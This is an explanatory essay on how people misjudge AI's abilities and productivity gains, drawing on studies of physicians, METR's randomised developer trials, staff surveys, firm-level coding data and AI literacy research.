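*Do as AI say* tested whether doctors judge advice differently when it is labelled as coming from an AI. Physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. The radiologists' lower ratings can't have come from spotting an AI's errors, because no AI had written any of the advice. They might have come from professional pride or from bad experiences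 with earlier software.

Not all physicians react as the radiologists did. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians gave higher ratings to advice labelled as AI than to advice labelled as human. All the advice in that study was correct. Both studies tested advice on X-rays, and doctors may react differently to a chatbot.

Shekar and colleagues found that medical experts rated the AI's written answers higher when they didn't know the source. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes the same pattern in earlier research, where people rated AI advice highly until they learned that an AI had written it.

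Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't always stop evaluators from recognising AI. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of expertise tried to identify the chatbot's answers. The beginner recognised 69 of 70, and the other two recognised all 70. The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians', which must have made them easier to recognise. A specialist who dislikes AI could therefore mark its answers down even when the study hides their source.

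Specialists may also hold AI to a standard that their colleagues don't meet. A doctor who spots an omission in a chatbot's answer may be comparing it with what she would write on a good day, while the patient's alternative might be a hurried reply from someone else. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, reports that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers. The studies generally found no major harmful errors in the AI answers, although physicians in one study rated a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. Lay people therefore often have good reason to like these answers.

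If the specialist who noticed 16 of the AI's 20 errors judges strictly, she might also reject some of its 80 correct answers. If she wrongly rejected 4 of them (5%), she would count 20 failures and arrive at the true error rate by luck. If she wrongly rejected 12 (15%), she would count 28 and underestimate the AI's accuracy by 8 percentage points. A specialist can therefore underestimate AI in her own field even when she overestimates it in others.

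### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Karpathy's explanation depends on AI being much better at tasks a computer can check than at tasks that need judgement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid, and on open-ended ones.

Their main evidence is an experiment by a team that included Kapoor and Narayanan, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team found two papers that human authors had submitted to a leading AI conference but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agent had to write its own paper, and the original authors graded it as they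 would a conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In each run, the agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and they pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

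Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the same question their own way, so they were specialists who might judge an outsider harshly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases, but say that the papers were unambiguously poor. The AI reviewers never accepted any of the drafts either, which is some evidence that the graders weren't simply prejudiced.

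METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found a similar contrast in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes people. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

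Performance can vary as much within a profession as between professions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how well coding agents do the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. These results complicate Karpathy's account because inference work is also programming. A programmer who has seen agents do well on ordinary software could overestimate how well they would do a colleague's work.

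Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than test tasks. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with estimates extrapolated from METR's measure, and finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The two sets of tasks differ, so the exact multiples matter less than the finding that the estimates are too long.

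The strongest evidence for the other side concerns AI research as a whole. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research work, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. If agents' poor judgement severely limited AI research, one might have expected progress to slow.

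The two findings could both be right. Anthropic's researchers can supply the judgement while agents do the engineering, which could speed up research a great deal even if no agent can run a project alone. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't examine the estimate closely. Mowshowitz wasn't replying to Kapoor and colleagues. Neely (2026) did respond to them in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, but he agrees with their argument that institutions will set the pace of change and doesn't discuss the chasm.

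Narayanan himself says that agents may soon overcome their limits in creativity and judgement. The boundary also moves whenever someone finds a way to score a task that used to need an expert. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples, including PostTrainBench, which gives an agent a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model and then tests the model automatically. This made part of an AI researcher's job verifiable. Mathematics is also becoming more verifiable, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language.

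AI companies can also use one model to score another's answers, which would let them train models on open-ended work such as advice. How well this works depends on which answers the judging model prefers. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared how a language model, lay people and specialists judged answers about diet and mental health. Lay people agreed with the model 80% of the time in both subjects, and specialists agreed with it less often. Telling the model to judge as an expert raised its agreement with specialists and lowered its agreement with lay people to 76%. The experiment used models from 2024, and current ones may be better judges. But if companies trained a chatbot with a judge that prefers the same answers as lay people, its medical answers could become more convincing to patients faster than they became more accurate.

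## How much faster technology workers think AI makes them

Programmers can often check an AI's code by running it, but they have no similar way to check how much time it saved them. They rarely do the same task both with and without AI, and the second attempt would be easier anyway. A programmer who says AI saved an hour is comparing the time the task took with a guess about how long it would have taken without AI. In 2025, METR compared such guesses with measurements and found that programmers thought AI had sped them up when, on average, it had slowed them down.

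### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers. They knew their projects very well, having worked on them for an average of five years and contributed an average of 1,500 changes. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting new code.

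Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if it seemed unlikely to help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

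Developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into three, as it could in studies that count lines of code or submissions.

The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. The forecasts, the developers' own impressions and the measurement were:

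| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed 80 minutes, but they had actually needed 119.

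The measured slowdown of 19% has a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no slowdown to a severe one. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

The measured times came from the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task, and the totals contradicted their overall impression. METR also had screen recordings of much of the work, and other ways of measuring the time gave similar results.

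### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine.

One of the five factors is the developers' familiarity with the work, since they slowed down more on tasks they already knew well and needed little help with. Another is the projects' size and complexity, as the developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated ones. A third is that much of what a developer has to know about an old project isn't written down. The AI couldn't read it, and the developer couldn't easily explain it.

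The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they accepted. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A developer still has to finish such work, which may take longer than starting from scratch.

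The last of the five factors is optimism about AI. Developers who expect it to save a quarter of their time will use it on tasks where it doesn't help, which would make their overestimate one cause of the slowdown.

Developers who used a similar editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown. The researchers also found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. They couldn't determine whether being in an experiment led some developers to use AI more than usual. They also couldn't rule out that much more skilled use would have helped, although they saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The study had only 16 developers, so comparisons between smaller groups are weak, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single one.

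The trial's setting also limits how far its result applies. An expert on a ten-year-old project is close to the worst case for an AI assistant, and someone starting a small new program might have gained a lot from the same tools. In earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, developers were 56% and 21% faster with AI on artificial tasks. One task was to write a very simple web server, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. The results of the trial and these experiments could all be correct for the tasks they tested.

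### The mistake about speed

The slowdown measured in the trial is out of date, because the models it used are several generations old and current ones can do much more of the work without help. The difference of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured is the more lasting finding, because it doesn't depend on AI slowing developers down. Someone who mistakes a 19% slowdown for a 20% speedup probably can't tell a 20% speedup from a 60% one either.

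The evidence that developers overestimated AI's benefit is also stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the favourable end of the interval, their estimate was still 22 points too optimistic.

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated quite well with the time the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But they misjudged how much difference AI would make, and the hours they spent using it during the study hardly changed their minds.

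The sample is small, though, and the gap may not be typical. METR knows of no other study that asked people to estimate a quantity and also measured it for those same people.

### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The results, published the following February (METR, 2026), cover 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time.

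METR thinks the true savings were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer took part but finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another said that working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

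Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. Across all ten, it would save 18.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

This argument relies partly on developers' own opinions about which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt such opinions. A reanalysis of the data METR released allows a rough check. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The predictions were therefore somewhat useful, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average. The real difference may be smaller, because the analyst tried different cut-offs and chose one that gave a larger contrast.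 The same analysis gives a saving of about 20% if half the sample was missing and resembled the cases where AI helped most, but this is a guess about the bias, not a correction for it.

Other problems could have pushed the estimate either way. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, then found it hard to say how long the first had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of tests and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times being compared weren't always for equivalent work.

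*Cyborg evals*, an online essay, argues that engineers who depend on language models are now slower without them than engineers were before such models existed. In its illustration, a job that took people eight hours in 2024 now takes them 20 without AI. If this is right, a trial today would measure both how much AI helps and how much skill people have lost. That would make AI look better than it is, which is the opposite of the bias from missing tasks.

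### Comparing one model with the next

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends giving every participant AI and varying the model, because this avoids the problem of unwilling participants and researchers can easily write new tasks for such studies.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a small trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a language model (gives an already trained model further training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

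Participants in this trial couldn't hold back tasks or switch to easier ones, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. It is strong evidence that newer models help more, at least on work like this. But the result was easy to check, because a program's running time can be measured, and AI is unusually good at tasks of that kind. The trial also doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. The figure of 1.8 is the gain from Opus 4.6 to a later model, which would come on top of any gain Opus 4.6 already gave.

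### Three times faster, twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

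The simplest reason a worker's overall speedup is smaller than the speedup on one task is that AI speeds up only part of the job. Suppose coding takes up 30% of a developer's time and AI makes it three times faster. Coding then takes 10% of the old working time, while the other 70% stays the same. The same work now takes 80% of the old time, so the developer is 1.25 times faster overall (1 ÷ 0.8). Even if AI made coding instant, the developer would be only about 1.4 times faster.

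The other reason is that people change what they do. In May 2026 METR distinguished how much AI speeds up the tasks people used to do, how much it speeds up the tasks they do now, and how much more valuable it makes their work. These measures can differ a great deal.

The developer in the example had a 40-hour week, with 28 hours of meetings, planning and reading and 12 hours of coding. With AI, the coding takes 4 hours, which leaves 8 hours free. She uses them to build charts and small tools with an agent. These would have taken 80 hours by hand, so she would never have made them before. They are useful, but worth only as much to her team as 12 hours of her ordinary work. Her gain now depends on the question:

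| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could she do her old week's work? | 40 hours ÷ 32 hours | 1.25 times |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken by hand? | 120 hours ÷ 40 hours | 3 times |
| How much more is her week's work worth? | 52 hours' worth ÷ 40 hours' worth | 1.3 times |

All three answers are correct. A person who says AI makes her three times as fast may be reporting the second one accurately. But she, her manager or an economist would be wrong to treat it as the third and expect three times as much useful work.

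METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer surveys in the second sense, in which case their figures would overstate how much more they get done. The difference could also partly explain why 59% of Anthropic's staff told Sacher and colleagues that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

### How far to believe the survey answers

Even the lower figures in METR's survey are opinions, and there are reasons to doubt them. The answers to two of the questions about value should have been reciprocals of each other, but they were noticeably inconsistent. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the 16 developers in the first trial. The survey covered different people and asked a different question, so both results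 could be true, but respondents' memories of last year's productivity are no more reliable than the developers' impressions were.

METR examined seven respondents who had given a figure of ten times or more on at least two questions. Two had done their work in public, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. It doubted the figures of two more because they described agents doing things that seemed beyond the agents' abilities. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

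METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overreacted to it and underestimated their gains. They may also do work in which AI helps less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is correct, knowing that people overestimate their gains from AI helps them avoid the mistake, but the survey can't show which explanation is right.

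The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. But nobody had to pay, and the answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their estimated salary.

Surveys at AI companies have been weaker still. METR notes that fewer than 20 people answered those published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 answered a Slack poll for the later Mythos model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of one of these surveys to argue that its models couldn't yet automate research, and concluded that the answers were little evidence either way. There were too few answers, the options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

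Staff surveys at Anthropic also produced a widely discussed figure of four times higher productivity with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details about the figure, such as the question's wording and how long people spent answering. *My picture of the present in AI*, a commentary that predates the Mythos announcement, gives a much lower estimate for research engineers, with a speed-up of about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and later about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. This estimate is one person's judgement and includes the effect of people moving to work that AI does well.

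### More code, but not clearly more software

Company records are a better check on these opinions because they don't depend on memory. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Its data run from January 2021 to March 2026 and include about 300 million events, such as a developer submitting code or closing a task.

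Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, compared the change in output at firms that had adopted an AI tool with the change over the same period at firms that adopted it later or not at all. This method assumes that output would otherwise have changed in similar ways at both groups of firms. They argue that when a firm adopted the tool depended largely on how long its legal and security checks took, which has little to do with how fast the firm was growing.

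They looked separately at agents and at coding assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions in a chat:

| Change after the firm adopted the tool | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not statistically significant) | 30% |
| Saved changes to the code | 9% | 20% |
| Submissions of code for review | 5% (not statistically significant) | 23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | small, not statistically significant | small, not statistically significant |

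For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work. The finished tasks didn't seem to get bigger either. Chen and Stratton trained a program to predict how long a task would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change.

The extra code was delayed in review. At most firms, another engineer reads new code before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. This could affect how developers judge their own speed, because the developer who submits the code sees the time saved while a colleague does part of the extra work.

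Some of the shortfall would have appeared even without problems in review. In a common textbook model of production, multiplying the amount of code by some factor multiplies output by that factor raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If coding is 30% of the job, 30% more code gives only about 8% more output (1.3^0.3), which the study was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So the study makes it very unlikely that agents had doubled these firms' output by early 2026, but it doesn't show that agents were useless.

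The figures are averages for whole firms, including developers who hardly used the tools, so enthusiastic users may have gained more. The results are also consistent with firms employing up to 13.8% fewer engineers because of agents, in which case each remaining engineer produced more than the totals suggest. The data end in March 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

### The pace of work at Anthropic

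The firms in the Harvard study are fairly ordinary users of AI. Companies that build AI models have the newest models and more experience using them, so their gains might be much larger.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging means adding code to the shared version of a program, so the figure counts only code that Anthropic accepted. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

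Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The size of the gain depends heavily on how much of the job is coding. In the textbook model above, eight times as much code gives 1.9 times the output if coding is 30% of the job, and 2.3 times if it is 40%. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer or less important code than a person would.

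METR's assessment of Anthropic, which relied much less on employees' opinions, measured how fast the company's models were improving. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on an index combining benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

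Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index measures well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the finding may not carry over to messier work.

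METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast on the main estimate, or 1.3 times as fast on the estimate that includes all developers. Neither number measures how much faster an individual employee works. An employee might do some tasks five times faster while the company's progress still depends on its computing power.

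Some people who follow the subject closely and are wary of inflated claims had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. If METR's main estimate is right, both underestimated the speed-up.

### Why working with AI feels faster

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people feel faster than they are, but they have tested few of them directly.

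Waiting for AI and reviewing its work are the best-measured ways it takes up developers' time. Becker and colleagues studied screen recordings of 74 tasks and labelled what developers were doing about every ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%.

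People might forget the time they spent reviewing and waiting because it doesn't feel like programming, but that would explain only part of the overestimate. Reviewing and waiting account for about 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI. A developer who forgot all 15 would remember spending 104 minutes, still slightly more than the 100 the task would have taken without AI and far more than the 80 developers believed it took.

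Lower effort could explain more. Developers may find it less tiring to describe a problem and read the answer than to type all the code themselves, and take this as a sign that the work went faster. Some of the developers said that AI made the work easier, and many kept using Cursor after the study, which makes sense if they valued the ease. But the researchers didn't measure effort, and couldn't tell whether developers had knowingly given up speed for comfort. That would be a reasonable choice, but it wouldn't make their time estimates accurate.

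People also use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, which can make their answers about speed higher than their answers about value. Most of the evidence for this is self-reported. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now chose tasks that suited AI. In the first trial, tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, which could mean that developers did more than they had planned, or only that the AI wrote longer code. Taking on extra tasks doesn't explain why developers in that trial overestimated their speed, because they had fixed their tasks in advance.

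A simpler explanation is that the difference was hard to see. Each developer in the first trial did about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so one awkward bug could easily hide a difference of 19%. When people can't judge clearly from experience, they may fall back on what they expected, and the developers' estimate afterwards (20%) was close to their forecast (24%). Nobody has tested this either, but it would explain why developers still made the mistake after so many hours of practice.

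### Real gains in late 2026

AI almost certainly saves programmers more time now than it did in early 2025. METR already thought so in February 2026, based on conversations with its participants and despite its doubts about the data. The trial with Fable 5 also measured a gain over a model released only months earlier. Newer agents can also finish whole tasks while the developer does something else, which the tools in the first trial rarely did.

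It is much less clear whether people still overestimate the gain. No published trial seems to compare the best tools of late 2026 with no AI, and such a trial would now be difficult to run because the people who benefit most would refuse to be in the group without it. A developer who says AI makes her three times faster may be right about the tasks she does today, but that figure would be wrong for her team's output if the team resembles the firms in the Harvard study. The study's data stop before the newest models, however. Executives' estimates of the time AI saves their companies usually rest on even less direct experience.

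The 40-point error of 2025 may have shrunk since then, or real gains may have grown to match what people already believed. A trial could test this by giving everyone the same task, assigning the models at random and asking each participant how much time the newer model saved.

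## Whether knowing more about AI corrects the estimate

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI corrects overestimates of it. Some of it suggests that lack of knowledge may be a cause. Nearly half of American adults think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and METR's staff, who had studied how people misjudge their speed, reported the smallest gains in METR's own survey. But the developers in METR's first trial spent many hours working with AI and still misjudged its effect by about 40 points.

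Researchers have tested whether knowing more about AI corrects overestimates of its capabilities by comparing people who know more with people who know less. The two best-known results seem to contradict each other.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, tested how well people judge work they have done with AI. In the first of two experiments, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared next to a GPT-4o chat window, and participants had to send at least one message about the problem before answering. At the end they estimated how many problems they had solved.

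The second experiment added a group without AI, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates. The average results were:

| | Problems solved (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT clearly helped people solve problems, but they still thought they had done much better than they had. In the first experiment, nobody solved more than 16 problems, yet participants estimated on average that they had solved 16.5.

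In the last row of the table, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people with it, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that AI made people overconfident. In the first experiment, the bias looked about twice as large with AI, but the people without AI came from an earlier study. The difference disappeared when Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group.

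AI may have changed what people were wrong about. Those without it overrated their own logic. Those with it seem to have overrated ChatGPT. After the first experiment, participants thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Their estimate before the experiment was 16.5, so working with ChatGPT on problems that it often got wrong improved their opinion of it. (A few people must have typed impossible numbers, because the answers vary too much for a 20-point scale. The estimate also rose in the groups of participants without this problem.)

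*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, attributes the overestimation to blind trust and says that most people rarely sent more than one message per problem. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT. But someone who copied every answer from ChatGPT would have scored 13.7 on average, slightly more than the participants did. Copying was a reasonable way to get a good score, and the participants' mistake was believing they had scored 16 or 17.

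### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overrate themselves most, while the most skilled underrate themselves slightly. In Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original experiments, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high, according to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise when it has been done well.

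Some researchers think the effect is partly a statistical artefact. If everyone who took a 20-question test guessed that they had scored 13, someone who scored 8 would be 5 points too high, and someone who scored 16 would be 3 points too low. A chart of the results would show the classic pattern, even though the low scorers were no worse than the high scorers at judging themselves.

Fernandes and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate a general tendency to overestimate from the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In the model, a person with skill θ has a true chance Φ(θ) of solving a problem, where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The person believes this chance is Φ((θ + b)/σ). A positive bias, b, raises everyone's estimate. Noise, σ, pulls estimates towards 50% when it is above 1, so that weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. The Dunning-Kruger effect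 requires a bias above 0 and noise above 1.

Without AI, the noise was 1.78 in the earlier study's data and 1.53 in the second experiment. With AI it was 1.01 and 1.13, and neither value is clearly different from 1. The estimates from the first experiment give these results for a weak and a strong performer:

| Real score (of 20) | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
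| 13.8 | 13.2 | 16.5 |

Without AI, the strong performer is slightly too modest. With AI, both performers overestimate by about 3 points.

The usual pattern therefore disappeared in the model, but some of it remained in the raw scores. In the first experiment, people who solved 13 problems or fewer overestimated by 4.5 on average, and the 22 people who solved 16 overestimated by 1.7. More than half of the participants solved 14, 15 or 16 problems, and this bunching makes any effect of skill harder to see.

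It is also unclear who the least skilled people were, because nobody tested the ChatGPT users' logic without ChatGPT. A low scorer might be a poor reasoner, or a decent one who rejected several of ChatGPT's correct answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* makes a similar point about AI-assisted work in general. With AI, a novice's essay can now look like an expert's, so writers can no longer use the quality of the result to judge how much they understand.

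### People who say they know AI well

At the end of the first experiment, participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT that he would have expected people who know AI to be better at judging their performance with it.

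These correlations are small. Based on the spread of answers in the first experiment, someone who claimed more technical knowledge than about five in six participants would have overestimated by about 4.3 problems, compared with the average of 3.5. People with more technical knowledge solved no more problems than other participants.

A bigger problem is that participants rated their own knowledge. People who rate themselves highly on everything would claim both to know a lot about AI and to have scored well on the test, which would produce the correlation even if real knowledge of AI had no effect on anyone's judgement. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported literacy may be inflated. They could have checked by also giving the questionnaire to the participants who took the test without AI. If those in this group who claimed to know a lot about AI had also overrated their logic,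 the cause would probably be a general tendency to overrate oneself. But only the ChatGPT users in the second experiment answered the questionnaire.

The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people who feel knowledgeable about AI are no better at judging their own results when they use it, but weak evidence that learning about AI makes their judgment worse.

### Willingness to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI. Most of the paper's seven studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests rather than self-ratings.

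In one study, 234 students said how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from not using it to submitting its text unchanged. Students with lower test scores were willing to use it more. In another, a nationally representative sample of 1,006 US adults rated on a seven-point scale whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or planning a date. People who got ten fewer questions right leaned about one point further towards the AI.

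The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as magical. Those who knew less about it agreed more strongly, for example, that AI seems like wizardry, and reported more awe. A program that picks good jokes will seem less magical to someone who knows that a program can learn which jokes people laugh at without having a sense of humour.

In the last study, half of the participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, and the other half considered tasks that don't, such as checking a news article's sources. Compared with people who knew more about AI, people who knew less were keener on it for the first kind of task and less keen on it for the second.

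Knowledge of AI accounted for about 10% of the differences between people in the study of five tasks, but less than 1% in a study of 1,000 people that asked about general readiness to adopt AI. The researchers measured what people already knew rather than teaching them, so other differences between people who knew more and people who knew less could explain part of the result.

### How both findings can hold

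Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI, while Fernandes and colleagues measured how accurately people judged their own results. A student can be willing to let a chatbot write a poem without expecting the poem to be good.

In the study of 1,000 people, participants rated how capable AI is of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. People who knew less about AI rated it as less capable, even though they were more willing to use it. These ratings give no sign that the people who find AI most magical have the highest opinion of its abilities. Selling AI as magic may still make consumers overestimate it, as the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of the research for teaching, suggests.

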